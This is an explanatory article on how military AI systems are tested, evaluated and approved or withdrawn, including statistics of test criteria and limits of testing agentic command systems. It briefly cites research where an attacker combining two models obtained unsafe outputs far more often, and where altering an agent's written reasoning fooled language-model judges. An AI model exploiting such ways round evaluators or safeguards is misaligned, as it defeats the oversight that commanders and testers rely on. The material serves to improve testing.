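# How testing standards and command pressure shape decisions to field or withdraw military AI

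## How a military AI system is approved, restricted or withdrawn

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to track incoming missiles, pick out vehicles in drone footage, aim guns and, more recently, draft options for commanders. Before a unit receives such a system, an authorized official has to judge that it works well enough and that its risks are tolerable. That judgment depends on test results, but also on the enemy's behavior, the budget and the schedule. Some of the people who produce the test results work for the office that has to deliver the system. Most public documents on these decisions come from the US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since September 2025.

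A military AI system is safety-critical if its failure can kill, whether or not it fires anything. The oldest examples are automated air defenses such as the US Navy's Phalanx gun, which engages incoming missiles according to rules that engineers wrote and can inspect. In machine-learned target recognition, nobody writes a rule for "enemy drone". Developers instead train a model on many labeled images, and testers find its mistakes largely by trying it out. The newest kind is the agentic system, which pursues a goal over many steps and chooses its own tools and information, usually with a language model at its core. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes one called Agent Network, which the Pentagon launched in June 2026. Its agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders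 with options.

Agent Network does not fire weapons, but a wrong targeting option can still kill people. For this reason, *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software that fuses sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. This matters because the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, covers only weapon systems.

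### Testing, evaluation and the fielding decision

Suppose an army wants a machine gun that shoots down small attack drones. The gun sits on a motorized turret with cameras. A machine-learned model sorts what the cameras see into categories such as hostile drones, friendly drones and birds, and the turret aims. In one mode, a soldier approves each target. In the other, the gun selects targets and fires on its own while a soldier watches, with a switch to stop it. This gun is hypothetical, but it closely resembles Bullfrog, an AI turret that Allen Control Systems is to supply for a US Marine Corps air defense vehicle. According to Roaten, in *US Marine Corps awards contract for L-MADIS autonomous weapon*, the company says that Bullfrog has a maximum effective range of 800 meters and that the US Army and Navy have already deployed it.

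Suppose an army requires a gun that uses AI to destroy 90 percent of attacking drones before they come within 200 meters. In a trial, it destroys 43 out of 50, or 86 percent. Testing produces that figure, and evaluation compares it with the requirement and finds a shortfall. Whether 50 drones are enough to support any verdict is a statistical question that belongs to the setting of test criteria. The fielding decision is a third, separate judgment. A general whose base suffers drone attacks every night may still want the gun at 86 percent, while a general whose base has never seen a drone may not want it even at 95 percent.

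Richard and colleagues make the same distinctions. Testing generates data under stated conditions, and evaluation judges the data against stated criteria. The authority that decides whether to field the system, typically outside the test organization, weighs the result alongside operational need, cost and schedule. American rules also keep these activities separate. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), the Pentagon's standing instruction on the subject, bars a major program from going beyond a small first production run until the operational test office has sent its report to the defense secretary and Congress, but the report does not have to be favorable.

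### The counter-drone gun from requirement to use

A unit's need becomes a program when it is endorsed through the requirements system and a program manager takes charge. A new Joint Forces Requirement Process replaced the older requirements system in January 2026, according to the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*. The program manager answers for cost, schedule and delivery, and sets up a working group of testers, users, safety officers and AI specialists. The group's first job is to confirm that the requirements are measurable and testable, such as "destroy 90 percent before 200 meters" rather than "protect the base."

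The gun may also need a senior review, an extra approval that Directive 3000.09 requires for certain autonomous weapons. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The gun is therefore autonomous in its second mode but only semi-autonomous in its first, in which a soldier chooses the target. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) sets out the procedure. The under secretary for policy, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretary for research must approve the weapon before formal development starts. Before fielding, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition. The deputy secretary of defense may waive the review for urgent military need.

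The 2023 version of the directive exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles, provided that they target equipment and not people, Breaking Defense reported. The hypothetical gun could use that exemption if it were bolted to an uncrewed supply truck and limited to drones, but not if it were permitted to fire at people. These rules may change. A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the defense secretary what would protect troops and allies if the revision sped up fielding or compressed testing.

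Developmental testing comes next. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, describes it as testing by contractors and the government to get feedback on a design before initial production or deployment. The contractor's engineers fly drones at the gun on a desert range, see that it loses its target when two drones cross, retrain the model and fly again. A failure at this stage is useful because the purpose is to find faults while they are cheap to fix. The program manager keeps a list of deficiencies, holds regular boards to review them, and appoints a trusted agent to help identify data for the independent tests that follow. The choice of data matters especially for machine-learned systems, because a model can score well on images it has already seen.

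Operational testing checks whether ordinary troops can make the gun work under realistic conditions. An operational test agency, a government body separate from the program office, plans and runs the trial and writes its own evaluation. In the Army, this is the Army Test and Evaluation Command. The initial operational test must use trained operators, equipment representative of what units will receive, and realistic combat conditions, including the threats the system would meet. The contractor's staff may take part only to the extent that they would support the system on real missions, so the engineer who kept the gun working in its desert trials cannot adjust it for the soldier during this test. If the gun is on the Pentagon's oversight list, the operational test office must approve the test plan beforehand, and it independently analyzes the data afterwards.

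The gun scores its 86 percent in this trial. The soldiers also find that the model mistakes some friendly drones for hostile ones at dusk, a problem that had not appeared on the desert range.

In the Army, an acquisition official approves equipment for fielding through a "materiel release", a finding that it is safe, suitable and supportable. McCallum (2026) explains in *Army Signs Streamlined MRP Aligning Authority with PAEs to Accelerate Capability Delivery* that a new policy gives this authority to portfolio acquisition executives, who are also responsible for delivering the equipment. In a pilot of the policy with 26 programs, each program first set its risk tolerance based on urgency, intended lifespan, scale of fielding and system complexity. It then selected the requirements relevant to its product, whereas the old process started with a long checklist and let programs argue for removing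 items. McCallum, who leads materiel release policy for the Army, calls the pilot a clear success because programs reported less paperwork and quicker decisions, but he gives no accident or failure rates. The argument for the change is that one official can weigh schedule, safety and upkeep together, but pressure to meet a delivery date could influence that official's decision.

Finally, the unit commander decides where to place the gun, which mode to run it in and who watches it. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Pentagon statement that the human operator and the chain of command, not the software, are responsible for lawful use.

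An urgent need changes the order of these steps. For equipment that the Pentagon can field in under two years, the Department of Defense instruction allows a shorter evaluation before deployment. A further assessment after deployment informs a "disposition decision" about the system's future, so part of the evidence comes from use in the field. Counter-drone weapons are likely candidates for this faster process. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reissued guidance meant to reform the approval process for buying and fielding them.

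Responsibility for testing may also change. After a Pentagon memorandum of September 30, 2026 on autonomous warfare, National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* named a joint task force as the body to watch for operational testing of autonomous systems. The same task force would handle training and deployment, which should make its trials realistic but makes their independence doubtful.

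### Four outcomes

The official with the gun's test report can field the gun as it is or field it with limits, such as using it only in the mode where a soldier approves each target, or only at bases that fly no drones of their own at dusk. The Army has long had formal versions of limited fielding. A U.S. Army memorandum from the early 2000s revised the rules for one of them, the interim release. This release covered only equipment that had not yet reached its production decision, and the memorandum limited it to Stryker brigades, the Digitized Corps and other units that Army headquarters chose. At the production decision, the equipment had to receive a full or conditional release or go back to its developer.

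The Army has also loosened some limits on equipment that soldiers try out in tests and experiments. Its test command writes a safety release for this equipment, stating the hazards and the residual risk (the danger left after all planned fixes). Sumpter (2025), in *ATEC streamlining Safety Release process to accelerate evaluation*, reports that these releases used to specify a unit, a place and an expiry date. The command has since removed restrictive language, offered releases with late expiry dates or none, and waived the requirement for some releases. A release without an expiry date is valid only while the hardware and software stay the same.

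The other two outcomes arise once a system is in service. If a fault appears, the military can keep the system, with or without a repair, or withdraw it. Canceling a program before any unit receives the equipment also counts as withdrawal. Keeping a faulty system is often reasonable, because the fault may be rare, the repair may be close, and the alternative may be a soldier with a rifle. But nobody can make that decision unless someone notices the fault, and an unmonitored system stays in service by default. Under the Department of Defense instruction, program managers are supposed to set triggers for a fresh evaluation, such as the passage of time or a change of mission, but practice looks less consistent. In October 2026 GAO reported on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*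 (2026), officials on six had identified risks in operational use, while officials on three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage.

### Two ways to be wrong

An official deciding whether to field a military AI system can approve a bad one or withhold a good one. If the official approves a bad counter-drone gun, it can harm nearby soldiers, the crews of friendly aircraft, and civilians hit by falling bullets. The official can also be held responsible, because their signature is on the release. If the official withholds a good gun, drones may kill soldiers it would have protected. The casualty report will probably mention the drone but not the office that asked for another six months of trials, so the official is less likely to be blamed for the delay.

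That asymmetry should make officials too cautious, and critics of slow procurement say that it does. GAO found that 79 major programs expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first capability, but it does not mainly blame testers for the delay. Programs regularly start from unrealistic business cases, including optimistic assumptions about how the system will perform in tests, and the problem is discovered late, during testing. Delays also directly affect program offices' budgets and contractors' revenue, which gives both a reason to be less cautious.

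Let *p* be the probability that the gun is bad, *B* the harm a bad gun would do in service and *G* the harm troops would suffer without a good one. The expected harm is *p* × *B* from fielding the gun and (1 − *p*) × *G* from withholding it, so fielding is better when *p* is below *G* / (*B* + *G*). If a bad gun would do nine times as much harm as the lack of a good one, the army should field it only when the chance that it is bad is under 10 percent. If the enemy then triples its attacks, so that *G* triples and *B* stays the same, the limit rises to 25 percent. Nobody has reliable figures for *B* and *G* in advance, and the formula doesn't account for the fact that different people bear the two harms. But it does show why the same test report can justify different decisions at two bases.

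### Command pressure and the authority to accept risk

Commanders in war accept risk all the time, and a rule that forbade it would get people killed. The Army writes its safety releases on that assumption. They now state each hazard both with and without its safeguards, which Sumpter says gives the unit commander options. A commander who reads that the gun confuses friendly and hostile drones at dusk might ground the friendly drones for that hour and switch the gun on. That commander knows the fault, has a military reason and will answer for the result. In the terms used above, the commander has a high *G* and has not changed the testers' value for *p*.

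Command pressure can distort the risk reported to the person approving a system. Orders, deadlines, career incentives or signals from superiors can discourage people from recommending a particular fielding decision. Suppose a general has promised Congress an AI-enabled gun by March, and the test officer, who is due for promotion, knows it. The officer reports the gun's problem at dusk as "minor anomalies in low light". The general then signs the approval form in good faith, accepting a risk that nobody has described to him, and the form looks the same as one that records an informed choice.

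Deadlines are hard to judge because a date may reflect an expected enemy offensive as easily as a promise to a legislature. The two situations differ in whether testers and evaluators can report a bad result and recommend delay without being punished. Pressure can also discourage fielding. If a commander makes it known after one accident that there must never be another, evaluators will write cautious reports and some good equipment will stay in storage.

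## How test criteria decide what passes

The hypothetical counter-drone gun destroyed 43 of 50 drones, and the army had asked for 90 percent. Whether the gun failed depends on the wording of the test criterion, the stated level of performance or safety that a system must show to pass. If the criterion is 90 percent in the trial itself, the gun needed to destroy 45 drones and failed. But luck has a large effect on a score from only 50 drones. A gun that destroys 90 percent of drones in the long run will destroy 43 or fewer in about 23 percent of such trials, and a gun that destroys 85 percent in the long run will destroy 45 or more in about 22 percent.

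The army can allow for luck in two opposite ways. It can pass the gun only when it is 80 percent confident that the long-run hit rate is at least 90 percent. The gun then needs 48 hits, because a gun with a long-run rate of exactly 90 percent would get 47 or more in 25 percent of trials, which is above the 20 percent allowed, but 48 or more in only 11 percent. Or the army can presume the gun is good and reject it only when it is 80 percent confident that the long-run rate is below 90 percent. The gun then needs only 43 hits. All of these rules fit the phrase "a 90 percent requirement", but the gun passes only the last one.

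### From a need to a number

A criterion begins as a need, such as protecting bases from small drones. The starting points in the requirements process the Pentagon adopted in January 2026 include "joint operational problems" and the needs of the commands that run operations, according to AFACPO, a website that summarizes acquisition policy. Requirements staff and the program manager's working group then have to turn the need into numbers. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), a general study of defense equipment, recommends that requirements also be technically achievable and worth their cost over the equipment's life.

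Every numerical criterion leaves something out. "Destroy 90 percent before 200 meters" is measurable, but it doesn't cover birds, friendly drones or poor light. Behavior that depends on judgment is the hardest to specify. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives the example of a robot arm that must avoid objects while it picks up a tool. Engineers may write requirements so detailed that they conflict, since the arm must touch nothing and must also grasp the tool. Or they may strike out the autonomous behavior as "untestable" and keep only a very general requirement. If engineers dropped a rule that the gun should hold its fire when a target's identity is doubtful, the gun could pass every test without anyone having checked that behavior.

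Requirements that compare a machine with people have the same problem, even though they look easier to test. If the gun must recognize drones "as well as a soldier", someone has to decide whether that means the best soldier or an average one, and whether the soldier is fresh or six hours into a watch. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) says that such requirements are ambiguous and that AI makes them worse, because small changes in the surroundings can produce large changes in the machine's results. It also says that Directive 3000.09's demand for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" has to become a testable hypothesis. Testers could, for example, measure how often a soldier stops the gun within two seconds. That measure is useful, but it doesn't show whether the soldier understood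 what the gun was about to shoot.

Officials can also lower a criterion after the test. Military requirements often have a threshold (the minimum) and an objective (the level the user would like). The Department of Defense expects fuller data on AI systems to let programs accept a missed threshold in exchange for a better-than-expected result elsewhere, provided the mission still succeeds. If the gun hits 86 percent of drones but at 400 meters instead of 200, the trade is sensible because soldiers may get a second chance at the ones it misses. The trade is less convincing if the program office looks for compensating strengths only after seeing the score.

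Redefining which runs count is harder to notice. Suppose three of the gun's seven misses involved drones that flew in from behind a building, and the program office argues that no gun could have detected them. Without those three runs, the score becomes 43 out of 47, or 91 percent, and the gun passes. Some exclusions are fair, for instance when a target drone crashes on its own before coming within range. Testers can protect the result by writing the exclusion rules before the first flight and by reporting the score with and without the excluded runs.

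The contract can also prevent testers from measuring a criterion. A contractor may treat its training images as trade secrets, and if the government did not buy access to them, testers cannot check whether the gun's test images resemble them. The Department of Defense suggests that programs sometimes ask for bids with different levels of data sharing, so that they can see how much extra testing they would need if the contractor withheld data. If testers can't examine the model separately, they have to look for typical machine-learning faults in the behavior of the complete gun.

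### DoD Manual 5000.101

In December 2024, the Pentagon's operational test office issued *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which sets rules specifically for operational tests of AI. The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labeled examples, as the gun's classifier does. It doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, or generative AI, including agentic systems built on language models. The test office intends to add both when test methods mature.

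The manual's most important safeguard is the separation of examples into four sets. Developers train the model on the first and adjust its settings with the second. Developers and testers share the third, which they use to measure the finished model. Testers withhold the fourth, the independent test set, so that developers cannot tune the model to it. This set may not contain any example from the other three, and it has to represent real operations, including unfamiliar conditions and erroneous inputs.

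Testers must also evaluate the model inside the complete system, together with its operators. A gun with a good classifier can still be dangerous if the soldier cannot tell when it is behaving oddly, so the test must cover whether users recognize unexpected behavior and react in time. Testers must examine the consequences of a system error and include attacks such as data poisoning, in which an enemy corrupts the examples a model learns from. They must define in advance what makes the test itself adequate, for example by measuring how closely the test data match the place where the system will operate.

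The manual requires programs to choose metrics but sets no minimum score. The required level comes from the requirements process, so a program can follow the manual and still pass a poor system if the requirement is low. For systems on the Pentagon's oversight list, the director of operational testing can also approve exceptions to the procedures.

The manual appears to still be in force. The Department of War's official list, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, included it in July 2026 and recorded no changes. The 2025 guidebook on AI-enabled systems is partly out of date, because it explains requirements in terms of the system that the Pentagon has since replaced. The manual tells testers to evaluate five ethical principles, under which AI must be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The guidebook, published two months later, omits "equitable", although it still tells testers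 to look for unwanted bias in data. It also says that there are no well-established metrics for these principles.

### How many clean trials are enough

Firing at a friendly aircraft is usually worse than missing a hostile drone, so the army may want to know that the gun would fire at a passing friendly drone less than once in 1,000 passes. Testers can fly friendly drones past the gun and fail it if it fires even once, but they need to know how many passes to fly.

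Let *p* be the failure rate that the army wants to rule out, and *C* the confidence that it wants. A gun that fails at rate *p* gets through one trial with probability 1 − *p*. If the trials are independent, it gets through *n* of them in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The army wants a gun that bad to pass with a probability of no more than 1 − *C*, so the smallest sufficient test has (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 1 − *C*. Taking logarithms of both sides and solving for *n* gives

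*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*),

rounded up to a whole trial. To rule out one failure in 1,000, the gun needs 2,995 clean trials at 95 percent confidence and 1,609 at 80 percent. To rule out one in 100, it needs 299 and 161. A useful shortcut at 95 percent confidence is to divide 3 by the failure rate. The method is also common outside the military: ASTM (2023), a standards organization, publishes a standard practice for calculating an upper limit on the failure rate when a sample contains no failures.

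At 20 passes a day, 2,995 trials would take 30 working weeks, and 1,609 would take a little over 16. That difference is a strong argument for accepting 80 percent confidence when drones are attacking bases every night. But a small test supports only a weak claim. If the gun ignored 50 friendly drones in a row, the army could rule out failure rates above about 6 percent, or one in 17, with 95 percent confidence, but it could not rule out lower rates. Here, 95 percent confidence means that a gun with a failure rate right at the limit would pass the test only 5 percent of the time, not that the gun has a 95 percent chance of being safe.

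### Passing a bad gun and failing a good one

A test can pass a bad gun or fail a good one. *Reliability Demonstration Plans*, a chapter of a British defense manual from the Safety and Reliability Society (SaRS), calls the chance of accepting unacceptable equipment the consumer's risk and the chance of rejecting acceptable equipment the producer's risk. It sets separate limits for acceptable and unacceptable reliability because only an infinitely long test could distinguish equipment just above a single limit from equipment just below it. For the gun, the army might call one failure in 100 unacceptable and one in 1,000 acceptable. The table compares three possible tests.

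| Test | Chance of passing a gun that fails 1 time in 100 | Chance of rejecting a gun that fails 1 time in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 161 trials, no failures allowed | 20% | 15% |
| 299 trials, no failures allowed | 5% | 26% |
| 473 trials, one failure allowed | 5% | 8% |

Raising *C* from 80 to 95 percent cuts the risk of passing the bad gun from 20 to 5 percent. But it also makes the test longer, which gives a good gun more chances for one unlucky failure. To reduce both risks, a program must run more trials and allow some failures. In this example, 174 extra trials cut the risk of rejecting the good gun from 26 to 8 percent without making it easier for the bad gun to pass.

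In commercial markets, the manufacturer of an unreliable product pays through warranty claims and lost sales. The National Research Council found that in defense, the government and military users carry most of the risk, partly because the government commits to large purchases early. The soldiers who will stand next to the gun usually have no say in the choice of *C*. A test report should therefore state *C* and the number of trials, because "passed" could describe any row of the table.

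Statisticians can get more information from fewer trials. The Department of Defense recommends designed experiments, in which testers vary several conditions at once according to a plan, and sequential tests, in which each round depends on the results so far. It also recommends Bayesian methods, which combine new results with earlier evidence. These methods can save months, but a Bayesian analysis depends on the quality of the earlier evidence. If that evidence comes from a contractor's demonstrations in good weather, the analysis starts from an estimate that is too favorable and may therefore justify a short operational test.

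### Repeated attempts

A program may pass a test by repeating it, without improving the system. If a system fails 5 percent of its trials and the test requires 20 clean trials in a row, it passes with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. If the program may take the test three times and needs to pass only once, the chance rises to 1 − 0.64³, or about 74 percent. With five attempts it is 89 percent. The report of the successful attempt can be fully accurate, and misleading only because it omits the other attempts. If evaluators treated all 60 trials from three attempts as one test and required no failures, the system would pass about 5 percent of the time.

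Retesting after a real repair, as engineers do in developmental testing, is different. If the repair reduces the failure rate from 5 percent to 1 percent, the system's chance of passing the 20-trial test rises from 36 to 82 percent. A pass is then evidence, though fairly weak, that the repair worked. An evaluator who gave the repair a 50 percent chance of having worked before the test should raise that to about 70 percent after one pass.

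An honest retest therefore needs a diagnosis of the failure and an identifiable change to the system, and the report should still include the earlier failures. Testers should also repeat tests the system passed before, because fixing one fault can cause another. Retraining the gun to recognize friendly drones at dusk might make it worse at recognizing them at noon.

Machine learning makes it harder to distinguish a repair from another attempt. The Department of Defense manual allows developers to repeat training until the model reaches the required metrics, and it notes that several training runs on the same data can produce different models. A developer could train ten versions of the gun's classifier, score them all on the shared test set and submit the best. Part of that version's lead would probably be luck. The independent test set should expose this, because the luck is unlikely to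 carry over to images that played no part in the selection. That protection weakens if the program keeps submitting new versions and learning their scores on the same hidden images, because it is then selecting on those images too. The manual provides for the independent set to grow over time, and using fresh images for each attempt would avoid this problem.

### Why accuracy misleads when targets are rare

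Accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct, is a poor measure when the thing that matters is rare. The Department of Defense gives the example of a program that always predicts that terrorists are not about to attack. It would be correct almost every time but useless, because it would never warn of an attack.

Suppose the gun's cameras pick up 10,000 objects over several weeks, of which 100 are hostile drones and 9,900 are birds, friendly drones and other harmless objects. If the classifier is right 90 percent of the time on both classes, it flags 90 hostile drones and 990 harmless objects, so only about 8 percent of its 1,080 alarms are real. In the gun's autonomous mode, nobody would approve the targets. If a soldier had to approve each target, they would reject eleven false alarms for every real one and might soon stop looking carefully.

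Testers use two other measures to expose the problem. Precision is the share of alarms that are real, and recall is the share of real targets that the system finds. In this example, precision is 8 percent and recall is 90 percent. Developers can usually raise one, while lowering the other, by changing the confidence score needed to trigger an alarm. With a stricter setting, the system might find only 80 of the 100 hostile drones but flag just 99 harmless objects, raising precision to about 45 percent. The better setting depends on the mission. Commanders may prefer more alarms at a base with no friendly aircraft nearby, but they could not accept them at a base next to a civilian airport.

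Some developers combine precision and recall into a single score, such as the F1 score, which gives them equal weight. The Department of Defense objects that commanders rarely value the two equally and that some levels of either are unacceptable regardless of the other. It wants testers to check that the measure used in training matches what military users care about. The meaning of error rates in the news also depends on how they are calculated. For example, the 10 percent reported for Lavender, an Israeli system that lists suspected militants, could be a share of the people listed or of everyone it assessed.

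The mix of objects in the test also changes precision. If half the test images show hostile drones, the same classifier has a precision of 90 percent, compared with 8 percent in service. But with a realistic mix, a thousand images would include only ten hostile drones, far too few to measure recall, and testers would need 29,900 images to include 299. The Department of Defense accepts that a statistically typical set can be insufficient or even counterproductive when a system must handle very rare events. A practical solution is to include many extra examples of the rare target, measure the error rates for hostile and harmless objects separately, and then calculate precision for the mix the unit expects to meet.

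### Tests in the wrong conditions

The formula for clean trials is valid only if test conditions resemble those in service. Suppose the gun wrongly fires at friendly drones in 30 percent of passes at dusk and in 0.1 percent of passes at other times, and that a tenth of passes in service happen at dusk. Its overall failure rate is then 3.1 percent, about three times the limit of one in 100. But if all 299 trials take place in daytime, the gun has a 74 percent chance of completing them without a failure. The testers would then report 95 percent confidence that the gun meets the limit, which would be justified only for daytime use.

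Testers cannot try every situation an autonomous system might face. The Department of Defense estimates that weather, terrain, background clutter, enemy action and friendly forces could easily combine into billions or trillions of possible situations. Thirty factors with two settings each give more than a billion combinations, but eight well-chosen trials are enough to include every possible pair of settings among those factors. These trials can reveal that dusk and crossing drones together confuse the gun, but not how often it fails, and they may miss a fault that needs three conditions at once.

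Simulation can add thousands of trials, including ones too dangerous to fly. But 2,995 simulated runs without a failure rule out a given failure rate only in the simulator. The Department of Defense notes that a machine-learning model can react to image details that people and older software ignore, so a simulator adequate for testing a conventional gun may need new validation. The 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems treats simulation as a complement to live testing and recommends government-owned simulators that are independent of the developer.

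A target-recognition program that the US Air Force tried out shows how far performance can fall when conditions change. Tucker (2021) described it in the Defense One article *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate. It Was More Like 25%*. According to Major General Daniel Simpson, the program first received data from a sensor viewing a single missile at a slanting angle, then from another sensor viewing several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said it was right perhaps 25 percent of the time, while its own confidence was 90 percent, and he blamed the training data. These round numbers come from a talk about an experimental program, so they are weak evidence of how common the fault is. In September 2025 the Department of Defense was still warning programs that testing only in ideal conditions leads them to overestimate autonomous systems, but it gave no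 comparable test scores.

The program in the Air Force example had two separate faults. It was often wrong, and its stated confidence did not reflect that. The second fault matters a great deal if a unit lets the gun fire whenever the program's confidence exceeds 90 percent. A test criterion can address it by requiring that, of all the detections the program rated at about 90 percent, about 90 percent were correct. Testers have to check this with images from the sensor and viewing angle that the unit will use, because confidence ratings that are accurate on familiar images can be inaccurate on new ones.

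## Why test results stop holding for systems that change

Suppose the counter-drone gun does not fire at any of 2,995 friendly drones in a row, and the army concludes with 95 percent confidence that it will fire at fewer than one in 1,000. A month later, the contractor retrains the model to recognize a new kind of hostile drone. All the tests were done before the retraining. Whether the army can still rely on the results depends on how much the retraining changed the gun's behavior toward friendly drones, and the army cannot tell that from the earlier tests.

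### Claim, evidence and argument

Engineers call the full justification for trusting a system an assurance case. In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, most of whom work in the Pentagon's AI office, define it as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a claim about the system is true. Their main claim is that a system, while operating within its defined scope, will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks throughout its life. This claim covers how the system will perform in the future, but test results only show how it performed when it was tested.

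For the gun, the claim might be that it will fire at fewer than one in 1,000 friendly drones at a particular base. The evidence is the 2,995 clean passes. The argument is that the passes resemble service because the gun is the same, the drones fly in the same way, and the light is similar. When the gun passed its tests in daytime but failed at dusk, the evidence was still sound, but the argument was wrong because the light was different.

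Richard and colleagues think the weak part of testing agentic systems is the argument that test results will hold in the field. Testers can complete every required test and still have no good reason to expect the system to behave the same way once it is deployed.

### Eight assumptions behind military tests

To find out what the argument usually depends on, Richard and colleagues reviewed 26 public documents on testing AI and autonomous systems, mainly from the United States, Britain and NATO. They extracted 240 testing practices and recorded the assumptions about the system under test behind each one, keeping only those that a description stated or directly implied. Eight assumptions remained, in four groups: that testers can describe the system in advance (specifiability), that it stays the same (stability), that tests of its parts predict the behavior of the whole (composability), and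 that an operator can control it (supervisability).

| Group | What testers assume | How an agentic system weakens the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | They can sort possible behavior into classes and sample each class | It puts together new sequences of actions as it works |
| Specifiability | They know what inputs the system will receive | It chooses which sources to consult |
| Specifiability | The set of connected tools and databases is fixed | It can gain tools and helper agents after approval |
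| Stability | Repeated trials are independent samples of one stable process | Each step affects the next, and memory carries over between runs |
| Stability | Results stay valid until someone declares a change | Its memory alters its behavior without a new software version |
| Stability | The goal stays fixed | It reorders priorities as the situation changes |
| Composability | Tested parts behave the same way once connected | Agents exchange free-form messages that nobody specified |
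| Supervisability | An operator understands the system and has time to stop it | Fast, changing agents leave the operator less time and a less accurate picture of the system |

Sorting behavior into classes saves testers much work, but it can hide dangerous cases. Richard and colleagues describe an agent that proposes moving military units. One proposal transfers a maintenance unit between support areas, while another removes the unit protecting the main attack an hour before the attack begins. Both are "unit reassignments", so a tester who samples one case from that class might check only the harmless one.

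Memory makes the statistics of repeated trials less reliable. Suppose testers run 300 clean trials of an agent but use only three different starting memories. If the agent's failures depend entirely on its memory, the testers have covered only three cases. At 95 percent confidence, three clean trials rule out only failure rates above 63 percent, while 300 independent clean trials would rule out rates above about 1 percent.

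Tests of separate parts can also mislead, because two models that pass individually can fail when used together. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker tried to get unsafe outputs from two AI models. Each model complied less than 3 percent of the time when attacked alone, but the attacker succeeded 43 percent of the time by using both. The experiment did not involve a military system, so its figures are weak evidence of how often command software would fail.

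### How a naval map goes out of date

One scenario in the paper involves a group of warships. An agentic system combines surface radar, airborne surveillance, submarine acoustic sensors and allied reports into a shared map of the surrounding vessels. When it finds a gap, it decides for itself which platform to query. It also maintains the map across watches, so a relieving officer doesn't have to start again.

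Suppose the navy tests this system in March with an empty memory and approves it. At 2 a.m. one night in June, the radar picks up a small vessel, and the system infers from its speed and course that it is a fishing boat. It stores that inference alongside the radar track. At 4 a.m. a new officer takes over and sees a fishing boat on the map, with no indication that the label is only an inference. At 5 a.m. an ally reports an unidentified fast craft in the area. The system matches the report to the "fishing boat" and doesn't request an aircraft to check. Its guess has affected both what the officer believes and what information the system collects.

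Nobody has changed the software since March, so the navy's configuration records list the same version and no rule prompts a retest. The navy could clear the memory at every watch to restore the system it tested, but it would lose the continuity it wanted. Labeling each item in memory with its source would at least let the officer distinguish a sighting from a guess, but Richard and colleagues say operators of deployed systems rarely record these sources.

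### Claims that testers can still support

Richard and colleagues found that public testing methods can't support a broad claim such as "the system keeps a reliable map". They think testers could support narrower claims if newer methods mature.

One approach is to claim only that the system is reliable within a limited role and set of conditions, such as tracking surface vessels on peacetime patrol with two working radars. Developers of self-driving cars already state the roads, speeds and weather their cars can handle. This approach is harder to apply in war because an enemy will try to push the system outside its limits.

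Testers could also check the steps an agent takes to reach its final answer. A correct map is less reassuring if the system used only half its sensors to produce it. Human experts can review records of these steps, but this is slow, so researchers have tried using language models as judges. In one experiment that Richard and colleagues cite, changing an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised the judges' false-positive rate by up to 90 percent. Such judges may help find runs that a person should read, but they are not yet reliable enough to certify a system.

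A separate program can enforce some rules while the system runs. For example, it could block the agent from deleting a vessel from the map unless the officer agrees. This works for precise rules, but nobody can yet write "respect the commander's intent" in a form that a program can check.

Finally, testers can run the same task repeatedly from the same starting memory to measure how much the results vary. Without that baseline, they can't tell a real change from ordinary variation. Richard and colleagues cite a review in which seven out of ten recent designs for coordinating agents reported effects smaller than the variation between runs.

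Richard and colleagues inferred these problems from descriptions of testing methods and of agentic systems, without running experiments. They chose their dozen interviewees through personal contacts, and many of the methods they recommend come from preprints and have not been tried in military command. Classified programs may have already solved some of the problems. The best-supported finding is probably that test results can go out of date without a declared change to the system, because this follows directly from how memory and configuration records work. It is unknown how often this causes a serious error.

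The paper also leaves human supervision out of its assessment of possible solutions. Measuring supervision requires experiments with operators, and testers can't judge whether an operator trusts a system too much until they know how reliable the system is. This is a large omission, since a commander's approval is often the main safeguard, and that approval can become a formality.

### Fielding as a continuing decision

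The naval system will form memories in June that testers could not have included in their March tests. Some evidence about it can therefore come only from service, so the official who approves it has to keep deciding whether to leave it in use. Kapusta and colleagues similarly want any declaration that a military AI system is trustworthy to depend on continued work to keep it so, including new checks at intervals or after particular events.

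The approval needs an expiry condition. For the naval system, it might expire after 90 days, with a new type of sensor or on a move to a different sea, whichever comes first. A change of software version is not enough as the only condition, which is a weakness of the Army's safety releases without an expiry date. The approval also needs a named owner with the authority to suspend use, someone to monitor the system, and a trigger that the navy sets before deployment.

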